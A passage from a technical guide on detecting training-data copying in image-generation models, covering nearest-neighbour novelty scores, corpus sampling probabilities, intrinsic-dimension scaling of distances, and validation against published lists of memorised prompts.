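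The result depends heavily on *σ*. Suppose a corpus has 50 images and a model generates two pictures. The first is a copy, at a distance of 0.10 from its source and 0.80 from the other 49 images. The second is an ordinary picture, at a distance of 0.60 from all 50.

| Value of σ | Sum of weights for the copy | Sum of weights for the ordinary picture | Which appears more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.56 | The ordinary picture |
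| 1.0 | 36.6 | 41.8 | The copy |

Density behaves like the nearest distance when *σ* is small and more like the mean distance when *σ* is large. It handles duplicates well. With *σ* at 0.2, the film poster's 50 neighbours give it a sum of 44, so it correctly appears far less novel than either picture in the table.

Ren and colleagues treated high density as a sign of quality, because a picture unlike any training data is often a failed one. The creativity researchers who studied Artbreeder used a similar measure but treated low density as a sign of novelty. Both readings are reasonable, so a density score needs a separate check of whether the picture makes sense. For finding copies, density has little advantage over the nearest distance and adds a setting that is hard to choose.

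### Checking the best matches in detail

None of these scores solves the problem of partial copying, so the best matches still need a detailed comparison. This second stage can re-rank the 64 saved neighbours.

SSCD can also help with the second stage. Normally, it combines measurements from many positions in a picture into one embedding. Pizzi and colleagues skipped that step for one picture of a pair, which gave them an embedding for each position, and compared these with the ordinary embedding of the other picture. This produced a map of the matching areas. For the living room, the tester could use such a map to see whether the match comes from the sofa or the bare wall.

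The best detailed match can then replace the whole-picture similarity in the score. Held-out images need to go through the same second stage, because comparing many regions of 64 candidates makes chance matches more likely.

### A recommended score

For finding copies, the best general choice is the calibrated SSCD distance, with near-duplicates grouped, converted to a percentile of a held-out baseline. Calibration adjusts for subjects with many similar images, such as beaches, and the percentile is easier to interpret than a bare ratio. Ten other neighbours should be enough for the average, which leaves room for many duplicates among the 64 saved results. The tester should use the same number of neighbours for the baseline.

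The tester should report the raw distance alongside the ratio, because the ratio can be low even when no training image is very close. An image with its nearest neighbour at 0.50 and the others at 1.10 gets a ratio of 0.91, although 0.50 may be only a loose resemblance. To measure how much an image differs from the corpus, the tester should use a separate score, such as the mean distance to 10 distinct neighbours under SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, also expressed as a percentile.

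A report on the living room might contain these invented results:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest SSCD distance and cosine similarity | 0.30 and 0.96 |
| Calibrated distance, near-duplicates grouped | 0.75 |
| Percentile among 10,000 held-out photographs | 0.25 |
| Near-duplicates of the match in the index | 3 |
| Mean distance to 10 neighbours under SigLIP 2, as a percentile | 46 |
| Inspection | Same sofa, different painting |

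The two percentiles describe a fairly ordinary living room with one suspiciously close match, and the inspection explains why.

For a whole model, the tester should report how many images fall below the 1st percentile and how many would be expected to by chance, and show the closest pairs so that readers can judge them. The report should also give the version of the embedding network, the size of the index and its share of the training corpus, the source of the held-out images, and the prompts and guidance strength used to generate the images. Others need these details to repeat the test or compare its percentiles with those of another model.

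## How large the samples must be

A random sample of 10 million images is usually too small to contain the source of a copied picture, but it can be large enough to compare the average novelty of two models' images. If the sofa in a generated living room comes from one shop photograph, the search can find the source only if the index contains a version of that photograph. An average depends on thousands of ordinary neighbours, and a random sample has plenty of those.

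### The chance of finding a source

Suppose the corpus contains *m* copies of the shop's photograph, counting near-duplicates, and the tester puts a random fraction *f* of the corpus in the index. The sample misses any one copy with probability 1 − f, so it misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m.

In the running example, *f* is 10 million divided by 2 billion, or 0.5%. For a 95% chance, *f* must be 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which we get by setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *f*.

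| Copies in the corpus | Chance that a 0.5% sample contains one | Share of the corpus needed for a 95% chance | Images needed, out of 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 95% | 1.9 billion |
| 10 | 4.9% | 26% | 518 million |
| 100 | 39% | 3% | 59 million |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% | 6 million |

These are upper limits on the chance of finding the source, because the embedding may still place the copy too far from it.

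Searching a sample therefore finds mostly copies of heavily repeated images. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 generated images are copies. For 50 of them the source appears once in the corpus, for 30 it appears ten times, for 15 a hundred times and for 5 a thousand times. On average, the 0.5% sample would contain a source for about 13 of the 100, and 11 of those 13 would have sources that appear at least a hundred times in the corpus. The tester can't recover the true count of 100 by dividing by the sampling fraction, since 13 / 0.005 is 2,600.

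The formula also assumes that the tester draws images at random from the whole list. LAION's list tends to keep links from similar web domains together, so *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* used a consecutive slice of 8 million entries to look for groups of duplicates. Such a slice would be a bad choice for a novelty search, because it could contain every copy on a shop's website or none of them.

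Searching only images whose captions resemble the prompt may improve the odds with less computation, but it can miss close matches. In the same paper, one user's prompt, "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm", produced a close match to a LAION image captioned "Colorful Cattleya Orchids (2020) by JessicaJenney", which a caption filter could easily have excluded.

### Sample first, remove duplicates afterwards

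Removing duplicates before sampling leaves one copy of each image, so *m* becomes 1. Suppose this removes a third of the corpus, the proportion that Webster and colleagues estimated for LAION-2B. A sample of 10 million would then be 0.75% of what remained. A photograph that originally had 1,000 copies would have a 0.75% chance of being in the index, compared with 99% if the tester had sampled before removing duplicates.

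Grouping copies before sampling would raise the chance that an image appearing only once is in the index from 0.5% to 0.75%. That small gain matters less than the lower chance of including repeated images, because models copy those much more often. If the tester samples first, about 5 copies of an image that appears 1,000 times end up in the index, and grouping them afterwards is enough to stop them from distorting the calibrated distance.

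Sometimes the model's developers have already removed duplicates from the training set. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still copied some images even though its developers had removed at least some of the duplicates. When duplicates have been removed, the tester can sample the raw collection behind the training set, which still contains the extra copies. A match might then be a slightly different version of the training image, but it would still show what the model had copied.

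### How often copied images are repeated

The best-known evidence on realistic values of *m* comes from an attempt by Nasr and colleagues to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy its training images. They used CLIP embeddings to find the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data, then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, or 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they treated the group as a probable copy, because a model that isn't copying should produce different pictures from different random noise.

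They then compared the candidates with the training images and found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a pixel distance of 0.15. The paper reports that inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye raised the total to 109, but it also says that this step added 13, which would make 107.

Most of these images had at least 100 near-duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues put the training set at more than 2 billion images, but Nasr and colleagues put it at 160 million. If there were 100 copies of an image in the training set, a sample of 10 million images would have a 39% chance of containing at least one copy if the set held 2 billion images, and a 99.8% chance if it held 160 million. The number of copies is therefore of little use without the size of the corpus that contains them.

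The prompts came from duplicated images, which exaggerates the role of duplication. Nasr and colleagues also looked for copies of unusual training images, which they had picked out by mean distance. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual images in its training data. But Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its own, and each of those 3 appeared only once. A sample of the training data would almost certainly miss such images.

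Somepalli and colleagues typically found fewer copies in their 2022 search. Training images with a similarity above 0.5 to a generated image had an average of 34.1 duplicates, compared with 11.6 for randomly chosen training images. If an image has 34 copies in the training set, there is a 16% chance that a 0.5% sample will include at least one of them.

The average chance could be much lower than that, because a few images with many copies can raise the mean. If nine in ten sources had one copy and the rest had 332, the mean would be about 34, but a sample would contain only 9% of the sources. The researchers also counted duplicates only in the 12 million images they searched, so the full training set may contain more copies.

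### Two searches of LAION

Somepalli and colleagues carried out two large searches for copies, which differ in almost every respect.

| | 2022 search | 2023 search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Prompts | 9,000 captions from the searched images | 100,000 prompts written by users |
| Images searched | 12 million | About 400 million |
| Share of the training data | Less than 0.6% | About 40% |
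| Outputs with a similarity above 0.5 | About 170 (1.88%) | About 1,200 (1.2%) |

Somepalli and colleagues limited their 2022 search to 12 million images to keep storage manageable. The images came from a part of LAION that a program had rated highly for visual appeal, and Stable Diffusion's developers had used them in the last rounds of training. When the model produced a recognisable version of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, the search couldn't find the source because it was among the 600 million images used for the later stage of training but not among the 12 million.

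The 1.88% is probably an underestimate for this reason, but the sampling formula cannot correct it. If the 12 million images were a random 0.6% of the training data and each source appeared only once, finding 170 copies would imply about 28,000 copies among only 9,000 outputs. The sources must therefore have had many duplicates or been unusually common in the part searched, unless many of the matches were false. Taking the prompts from the same 12 million images probably also increased the number of matches, because it steered the outputs towards those images' subjects.

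The 2023 search in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* used random prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people had submitted to Stable Diffusion. It compared each output with a much larger set of 400 million images. If that set were a random 40% of the training data, it would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one copy of a source image that appears ten times in the training data, but only a 40% chance of including one that appears once.

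The researchers again considered their figure an underestimate, because SSCD doesn't recognise every copy. But some of the 1,200 matches were false, since pictures with simple textures got high similarity scores without copying. The paper doesn't give the number of false matches, so the true rate could be above or below 1.2%.

The measured rate of copying fell from 1.88% to 1.2% between the two versions, which is too large a drop to be chance. But the model, the prompts and the searched images all changed at once, so the drop does not mean that copying itself fell by a third. Removing duplicates from the training data may have reduced copying, while searching a larger share of the data should have detected more of it.

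### How many images to generate

If a fraction *p* of *q* generated images match, the standard error of that rate is

√( p(1 − p) / q ).

The true rate is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. For 100 matches among 10,000 images, the estimate is 1% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 40,000 images. By the same formula, the margin is about 0.3 points for the 2022 search of LAION and 0.07 points for the 2023 search.

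When copying is rare, it is hard to tell which of two models copies more. If 1.0% of one model's images are copies and 1.2% of another's are, each measured on 10,000 images, the difference could easily be due to chance.

When no generated image matches, the tester can set an upper limit on the true match rate, *p*, by finding the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of no matches. The formula can't be used here because it wrongly gives an error of zero. The chance of no matches among *q* images is (1 − p)^q, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If none of the 10,000 generated images matches, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable copying is below 0.03%, or about 1 image in 3,300.

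That limit covers only copies whose source is in the index. To get a limit for all copies, the tester has to divide that limit by the chance that the sample contains a copy's source.

| Copies of each source in the corpus | Chance that the 0.5% sample contains one | Copying rate that a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |

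Finding no copies in the sample is therefore strong evidence against frequent copying of heavily repeated images, but up to 600 of the 10,000 outputs could still be copies of images that appear once in the corpus. Searching 50 generated images against the whole corpus and finding no copies would give the same 6% limit. For images that appear once, a tester who can't search more of the corpus can generate proportionally more images to the same effect.

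These calculations treat every output as independent. If the model keeps copying the same sofa, the index either contains the source of all those copies or doesn't, so the result is much less certain than the number of images suggests. Generating several images from each prompt causes a similar problem. Using 1,000 prompts with 10 images each gives 10,000 images, but if copying depends entirely on the prompt, the upper limit on the copying rate after a search that finds no copies is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

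One image per prompt is therefore best for estimating a rate, but many images are better for finding out whether a particular prompt can ever produce a copy. Nasr and colleagues needed only 10 matching pictures out of 500, so they could detect a prompt that led to copying 2% of the time. With a single image, they would detect such a prompt once in 50 attempts.

### Captions or users' prompts

Using training captions as prompts can make copying look more common than it is in ordinary use. Somepalli and colleagues note that some captions contain key phrases closely tied to particular images, as "Canvas Wall Art Print" was to the sofa. They also note that experienced users add phrases that are common in LAION, such as "35mm" or an artist's name, so users' prompts can also lead to copying in this way. There is no standard set of typical prompts to serve as a baseline.

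Captions of duplicated images don't always produce copies, either. In the 8-million-image slice, the 2023 study found about 50 groups with at least 250 near-duplicates each and tested the models on 40 captions from each group. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied images from some groups, but only where the captions within the group were alike. Version 2.1 copied almost nothing from these groups, yet the search with users' prompts still found copies. If the researchers had tested only the duplicated groups, they might have concluded that version 2.1 had stopped copying.

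A tester should use recent prompts from real users to estimate how often people will get copies, and training captions to look for the worst cases. The tester should keep the two results separate, because a combined rate would depend on an arbitrary mixture of prompts. The extraction study's 94 images belong with the worst cases, and they can't be compared directly with the 1.88% or the 1.2% because they are a count of training images rather than a share of outputs.

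### Why average distance falls slowly

A larger corpus brings generated images closer to their nearest neighbours on average, even when the model copies nothing. How quickly the distance shrinks depends on the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, *d*, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This can be much smaller than the number of values in each embedding. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) gives the example of a helix. A point on it has three coordinates, but its distance along the curve is enough to locate it.

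Suppose the corpus images near a query are spread evenly over *d* dimensions. The number expected within a distance *r* is n × p × V × r^d, where *n* is the number of images in the index, *p* is the share of the corpus per unit of volume near the query, and *V* is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The chance that there are none within *r* is

exp(−n × p × V × r^d).

Averaging over all possible values of *r* gives

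mean nearest distance = Γ(1 + 1/d) / (n × p × V)^(1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When only the sample size changes, everything except *n* stays the same, so the distance is proportional to n^(−1/d). This kind of calculation is over a century old. Golubev, Iakovlev and Mazurenko (2026) trace it to Paul Hertz's 1909 work on gas molecules in *Intrinsic dimension of quantum sampling data from nearest-neighbor Hamming distances*.

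Going from the 10-million-image sample to the full 2 billion multiplies *n* by 200.

| Intrinsic dimension | Fall in average distance with 200 times as many images | Growth in the corpus needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 32 times |
| 10 | 41% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 23% | About 1 million times |
| 40 | 12% | About 1 trillion times |

The last column is 2^d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) use the same reasoning in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* to explain why a neural network needs so many more parameters to make finer distinctions.

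At 20 or 40 dimensions, a sample gives a reasonable idea of how close an ordinary image would come to the whole corpus. But even a modest fall in distance can matter when the tester uses a fixed cut-off. If *d* is 20, an uncopied image at 0.80 from its nearest neighbour in the sample would be at about 0.61 in the full corpus. A cut-off of 0.71 would flag the image in a search of the full corpus but not in a search of the sample.

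### What the dimension might be

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image collections vary widely. Golubev and colleagues estimated about 12.9 for handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, from nearest-neighbour distances in samples of 100 to 10,000 digits. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) reports values often above 30 for 2,048-number embeddings of ImageNet photographs, but often below 5 for three other collections used in search tests. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports that ImageNet and several other image collections have a much lower dimension than the number of pixels in each image. None of these figures is for SSCD embeddings of web images, so 20 and 40 are plausible values to try rather than measurements.

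The intrinsic dimension also depends on the embedding network. Mordacq and colleagues compared 33 networks, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and found that those whose embeddings had a lower intrinsic dimension generally classified images more accurately. Two networks could therefore give curves with different slopes for the same corpus.

Their method is closely related to the nearest-neighbour calculation. They join all the embeddings with the shortest possible set of links and measure how the total length grows with the number of images, *n*. There are about *n* links, each with a length roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), where *d* is the dimension being estimated, so the total is proportional to n^(1 − 1/d). The slope on a log-log plot is 0.95 if *d* is 20 and 0.975 if *d* is 40, so an error of 0.025 in the slope can double the estimated dimension.

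Two other common methods, which use the ratios of neighbour distances, have a more serious fault. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested them on data of known dimension. Both methods gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Schulte and Rügamer also proved that the intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer of an ordinary neural network to the next, although published estimates often show such a rise.

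A tester can avoid much of this problem by measuring how nearest-neighbour distance changes with sample size in their own corpus. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines intrinsic dimension by the slope of this relationship. For the tester, describing accurately how distance falls matters more than finding the true dimension.

Extending the line far beyond the measured sizes is still risky. Golubev and colleagues tested the slope on 10,000 artificial data points and found that it gave nearly the right dimension when the true value was below 6 but underestimated higher dimensions. Underestimating the dimension makes the predicted fall too steep. The derivation also assumes the corpus is evenly spread between the query and its nearest neighbour, which is doubtful when they are 0.80 apart and every embedding has length 1.

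### Images unlike anything in the corpus

The distance stops falling when an image lies outside the region that the corpus occupies. Imagine the corpus as points scattered over a tabletop and the generated image as a point above it. Adding points to the table reduces the sideways gap to the nearest one but not the height. If *h* is the height and *s* is the sideways gap, the distance is

√(h² + s²).

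As the corpus grows, *s* shrinks towards zero and the distance approaches *h*.

Suppose the image of a glass machine covered in moss has a height of 1.00 and a sideways gap of 0.32, so its distance in the sample is 1.05. In the full corpus, with *d* at 20, the gap falls to 0.25 but the distance falls only to 1.03. The distance of the beach image, which lies among the corpus images, falls from 0.60 to 0.46. A larger corpus therefore separates ordinary images from truly unusual ones more clearly.

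A copy's distance from the nearest picture can drop suddenly as the sample grows. The living room might be at 0.85 until the sample happens to include the shop's photograph, then drop to 0.30 and stay there unless a closer version turns up. An average over many outputs mixes these sudden drops with the slow decline in distance for ordinary images and the nearly constant distance for unusual ones.

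### Scores from different samples

Two testers who use different sample sizes can't compare their raw distances. If *d* is 20, the same generated images will appear about 12% farther from a random sample of 1 million than from one of 10 million.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that adding images to a corpus can never lower a test image's highest similarity to it. But if a larger corpus doesn't contain all of the smaller one, the smaller one can still have more close matches, depending on what each contains. They compared test images with ImageNet's training photographs and with 377 million LAION images, nearly 300 times as many. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of a set of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. For ImageNet's own held-out photographs, however, the figures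 were 0.14% for LAION and 2.67% for ImageNet.

Percentiles against a held-out baseline are easier to compare across index sizes, because a larger index shortens the nearest-neighbour distances of both the generated and the held-out images. They are still not fully comparable, because a larger index also contains more sources. The calibrated distance stays about the same for ordinary images, whose neighbours all move closer by the same proportion, but rises for a copy whose source is already in the index. For the living room, it would rise from 0.75 in the sample to about 0.98 in the full corpus if *d* is 20, just below the cut-off of 1.

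### Measuring the curve

Before relying on a sample to compare models, a tester should check how the scores change with its size:

1. Put the 10 million corpus images in random order, so that the first 1, 2 and 5 million are also random samples.
2. Search them in blocks and save each generated image's nearest distance after 1, 2, 5 and 10 million. A single search then gives all four results.
3. Average the distances for each model and for the held-out images.
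4. Plot the averages against sample size with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line with a slope of −0.05 corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of 20.
5. Compare the ten separate samples of 1 million with one another to see how much the averages depend on which images the tester drew.
6. Check whether the models keep the same order at every size.

The distances should be measured from generated images to corpus images, not between corpus images. Golubev and colleagues found that repeated items make the curve steeper when each item is matched to its nearest neighbour in the same collection, because larger samples contain more identical pairs. When the queries are generated images, a second copy of a corpus image is no closer to the query than the first.

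Here are invented averages for two models:

| Images in the index | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 2 million | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 5 million | 0.830 | 0.845 |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 0.831 |

A tester who searched only 1 million images would rate model A as more novel, while one who searched all 10 million would rate model B as more novel. Model A's line corresponds to 20 dimensions and model B's to 40. Model B's flatter line could mean that more of its pictures lie outside the region covered by the corpus, because they are either original or malformed. If both lines stayed straight up to 2 billion images, the averages would be about 0.62 for model A and 0.73 for model B.

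The number of generated images determines how small a gap between models can be distinguished from chance. If individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each model supplies 10,000 images, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.004 between the averages, so the result at 2 million is a tie. With only 500 images per model, chance could produce a gap of nearly 0.02, and the models' order at 1 million would be barely distinguishable from luck. Estimating an average distance still takes far fewer images than estimating the rate of rare copying.

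There appears to be no published curve of this kind for web-scale image embeddings, so a tester has no standard slope to use. Mordacq and colleagues come closest, but they stopped at 50,000 images, a 200th of the number in the running example. If the lines for two models are parallel, the sample is probably large enough to rank the models. If the lines cross or are about to, the tester should search more of the corpus before calling either model more novel.

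## Testing the score on known cases

The living room's low percentile suggests copying only if real copies score low and other pictures usually don't. A tester can check this on four sets of images whose right answers are already known, using the same embedding network, index and cut-off as in the main search. As before, percentiles are relative to the held-out baseline.

| Test set | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
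|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of images in the index | The original comes first, with a percentile near 0 | A fault in the preparation, index or embedding |
| Generated images known to reproduce a training image | The source comes first, with a percentile near 0 | The embedding copes with ordinary edits but not with a model's redrawing |
| Real images absent from training | Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 | The baseline has a different mix of subjects, or near-duplicates of training images remain |
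| Generated images that people judged to be new | Few low percentiles for copying, and high ones for unlikeness to the corpus | The score measures another kind of novelty, or the judges didn't know the source |

For the first set, the tester could take 1,000 images from the index and flip, crop, recolour or compress them. SSCD's training includes all these edits, so a good result would mainly show that the search works. A harder version would paste sofas from indexed photographs into pictures of other rooms, so that they fill 50%, 25% or 10% of the picture. The size at which the search stops finding the source is worth reporting, because the search will probably miss smaller copies too.

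The second set works only if the sources are in the index. A random sample of one image in 200 would leave out most sources that appear only once in the corpus, so the tester should add all the sources to the index. A few hundred extra images among 10 million will hardly affect other searches.

The third set must not include the photographs that define the baseline, because their percentiles would be evenly spread by construction. With 10,000 photographs in the baseline and 2,000 others in the test, about 20 of the test photographs should fall below the 1st percentile. That number would rarely be below 10 or above 30 by chance.

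### Published lists of copied images

Researchers often take known copies from a list of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 that Webster released in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023). Later papers usually call these prompts "memorised". Webster separates exact copies from template copies, in which most of the picture matches but one region varies. A typical template is a shop's photograph of a furnished room that exists in many versions, each with a different carpet colour. To label a template copy, someone has to find the source by searching and mask out the region that varies.

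Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found the list unreliable as a set of known copies. They report that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 prompts, though the categories they give add up to 335 (86 exact copies of the prompt's own image, 30 exact copies of another image and 219 template copies). Some of the 500 produce a copy only from particular random noise. Others give badly degraded pictures or seem to match the wrong training image.

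These faults greatly affect any test that treats every output as a copy. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, generated four images from each of 500 listed prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared them with all 500 reference images. Only 30.3% of the outputs reached an SSCD similarity of 0.5. Many of the outputs may not have been copies, so this result doesn't show how often SSCD misses a copy. Measuring that would require a label for each image, and the list only labels prompts.

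Other researchers filter the list. *You Don't Need All That Attention* keeps only prompts whose outputs have an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training image. Kim and No keep the 86 prompts for exact copies and add 372 from a newer list, requiring a similarity of at least 0.5 with 10 different random starts. This is reasonable for comparing ways to prevent copying, but not for testing SSCD itself, because the filter removes the copies that SSCD misses and so makes its recall look better than it is.

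People should therefore label the outputs by eye, without knowing the scores. Webster's labels are less circular because they rely mainly on pixel differences, with false matches removed by hand. But Webster shows obvious copies that the labels miss because the image is cropped differently or slightly distorted. A score that correctly flagged one of these copies would appear wrong.

Another practical problem is that the reference images are publicly available for only 430 of the 500 prompts, according to *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026).

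Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) compiled the newer list in *MemBench*, with 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2. They looked for the source of each generated picture with a reverse image search of the web, and people checked the matches. A match shows that the picture is on the web, so it is probably, but not certainly, a training image. Kim and No report that the prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 are not public.

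Even these matches don't all pass a strict test. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) measured how close a model's outputs came to each of 61 MemBench images and compared the results with those for control images the model had not memorised. It certified 36 of the 61 as reproduced, using a method that limits the expected share of errors among certified images to 5%. A version designed to detect occasional copying certified 46.

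When Majhi and Bagchi ranked each image against random images, the test wrongly counted 596 of 2,365 controls as copied. A picture generated from the caption of a sofa photograph will usually resemble that photograph more than it resembles a random image, even if the model copied nothing. The tester should therefore include uncopied pictures of the same subjects.

Those pictures should also come from similar prompts. Jaziri and colleagues could tell a public collection of memorised prompts from a non-memorised one without generating any images. Ranking prompts by their number of capital letters alone placed a memorised prompt above a non-memorised one 96.8% of the time. If the two groups of prompts ask for different kinds of picture, a score could separate the pictures without detecting copying.

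### Known copies from newer models

The lists are a poor guide to how often current models copy. Webster found 71 exact copies of the image paired with the prompt in Stable Diffusion 1 but 4 in version 2, while template copies fell from 45 to 21. Midjourney v4 produced 2 exact and 8 template copies in a manual test of around 100 prompts. Realistic Vision, which other developers made by further training Stable Diffusion 1, produced 90 exact copies.

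Researchers disagree about why version 2 copies less. Webster credits the removal of duplicates from its training data. Kim and No credit a change in the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. Version 1's encoder fills the unused space after a short prompt with near-copies of a single summary of the prompt, which strengthens that summary's influence. Version 2.1's encoder doesn't do this. Because both changes came with the new version, we can't tell from the fall in copying how much each contributed.

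Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. Neither model appears to have a public list of verified copies. A tester can make verified copies by training a model further on a few images until it reproduces them. *Steering Away from Memorization* did this with SDXL, a larger model from 2023, using 51 of Webster's prompt-image pairs. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that other researchers had trained on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 different images to preserve the model's general ability.

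Hong, Oh and Sung doubt that results from planted copies apply to models as their developers released them. This is a serious objection in work on preventing copying, but it matters less for testing a novelty score, which only requires pictures known to be copies. However, naturally occurring copies may be looser or more partial than planted ones.

Known cases can also come from small models trained from scratch. Majhi and Bagchi trained one on 200 CIFAR-10 images, and 401 of its 500 outputs were copies. With 1,000 images and the same amount of training, 2 were. Jaziri and colleagues trained a rectified-flow model, a close relative of diffusion models, on 4,096 small greyscale photographs of faces. By the end of training, 60.2% of its outputs were less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. Copying can therefore still happen with newer training methods,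 but these datasets are far too small to estimate how often commercial models copy.

### Measures that failed a swap test

A score can give the expected results on easy cases and still measure something other than copying. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 generative models: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on photographs of faces and 8 on bedrooms.

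The first search for copies used calibrated pixel distance. It found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive evidence of any from the other models. Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images were looser matches, with similar content but different pixels. For DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, fewer than 0.5% of outputs were matches of this kind.

Stein and colleagues then tested three automatic measures of memorisation:

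- **AuthPct** is the percentage of images that pass the authenticity test.
- **The C_T score** compares generated and held-out images by their distance to the training set, and is negative when the generated ones are closer.
- **FLS-POG** is the "percentage of overfit Gaussians", which should rise as a model memorises more.

In an easy first case, an image model reconstructed training photographs of faces at eight levels of accuracy, with 30,000 pictures at each level. As accuracy increased, AuthPct fell from nearly 100% to 20% and C_T went from positive to strongly negative, as they should. FLS-POG should have risen, but it barely did, even when the faces were almost exact copies. A tester could add graded copies like these to the first test set, since a good novelty score should fall steadily as the copies get closer.

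The measures did much worse on the outputs of the CIFAR-10 models. AuthPct and FLS-POG failed to separate models that copied more from models that copied less. C_T usually moved in the right direction, but how clearly it did so depended on the embedding network.

In the decisive check, Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with a test set the models had never seen. The models could not have copied those images, so any sign of copying should have disappeared. But AuthPct and C_T stayed almost the same, so both must have been measuring mainly something other than copying. Stein and colleagues could not run the check on FLS-POG because, they say, it doesn't use the training set.

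CIFAR-10's test set contains some near-duplicates of training images, which weakens the check slightly. But an experiment with artificial points, where this can't happen, showed the same fault. The points formed five clusters, and one model returned only the cluster centres. Its C_T score was −16.1, although it had copied no training point. A model that returned only training points scored −25.3, and a perfect model scored −0.2. C_T was mostly detecting a lack of variety. The perfect model's AuthPct was 41%, and Stein and colleagues treat values below 50% as a sign of memorisation.

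Their results for full-size images also give reasons for caution. The same trained DiT-XL-2 model had a C_T score of 34.3 with weak guidance and −43.3 with strong guidance. Strong guidance made its pictures much less varied, which could explain the change without any copying. On CIFAR-10, 72% of real test photographs passed the authenticity test, while the models' pass rates ranged from 77% to 94%. Even the models that had copied therefore scored as more original than real unseen photographs.

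Stein and colleagues recommend that researchers "directly search for and collect memorized images" using calibrated distance, but warn that this is labour-intensive and requires tuning. For ImageNet, they compared each picture only with training images of the same class and used 3 neighbours instead of 50. Their conclusions also depended on inspection by eye, which they don't list as a separate step. Some ImageNet outputs that the method flagged were hardly closer to the matched photograph than that photograph was to its own neighbours, so they gave no total. They didn't design the search to find pictures assembled from several sources.

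### Running the swap on a novelty score

A tester can apply the same check to a nearest-neighbour score given enough unseen images from the same source as the training set. For example, one index could hold GPIC's reserved million images and another a random million of its training images. Suppose 150 of 10,000 outputs score below a fixed cut-off against the training index and 110 against the reserved one. At least 110 low scores would then be expected without any copying, and only the extra 40 would be evidence of copying from the training images.

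Majhi and Bagchi turn this comparison into a statistical test. They pool the training images with an equal number of held-out ones, shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" 199 times, and recompute the measure each time. If the true labels give a stronger sign of copying than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is exact when the held-out images are a random part of the same collection.

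Several measures were tested on 4 small generators that copied heavily and 24 that copied almost nothing. All the measures detected the 4 heavy copiers. A simpler relative of C_T, without the shuffling, also flagged 10 of the other 24. With the shuffling, the share of outputs whose nearest real image was a training image still flagged 7, because a model's outputs can be closer to its training images than to other real images without reproducing any. A count of extremely close matches flagged none. Measures limited to close matches also reliably detected 10 copies planted among 500 outputs, while the nearest-neighbour share needed 50 copies. The tester should therefore count very low scores rather than rely on an average.

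### Precision and recall

A tester can use labelled images to calculate how often the score is right. In this invented example, people have labelled 500 generated images as copies and 500 as original, and the tester flags any image below a chosen percentile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 450 | 50 |
| Originals | 10 | 490 |

The search flags 450 of the 500 copies, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 10 of the 500 originals, so its false-alarm rate is 2%. Of the 460 flagged images, 450 are copies, so its precision is 98%.

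The first two figures can carry over to ordinary use if the test images resemble ordinary outputs, but the precision can't, because half the test images are copies. If only 1% of 10,000 ordinary outputs are copies, the search flags 90 of the 100 copies and 198 of the 9,900 originals. Its precision is then 90/288, or 31%. In general,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

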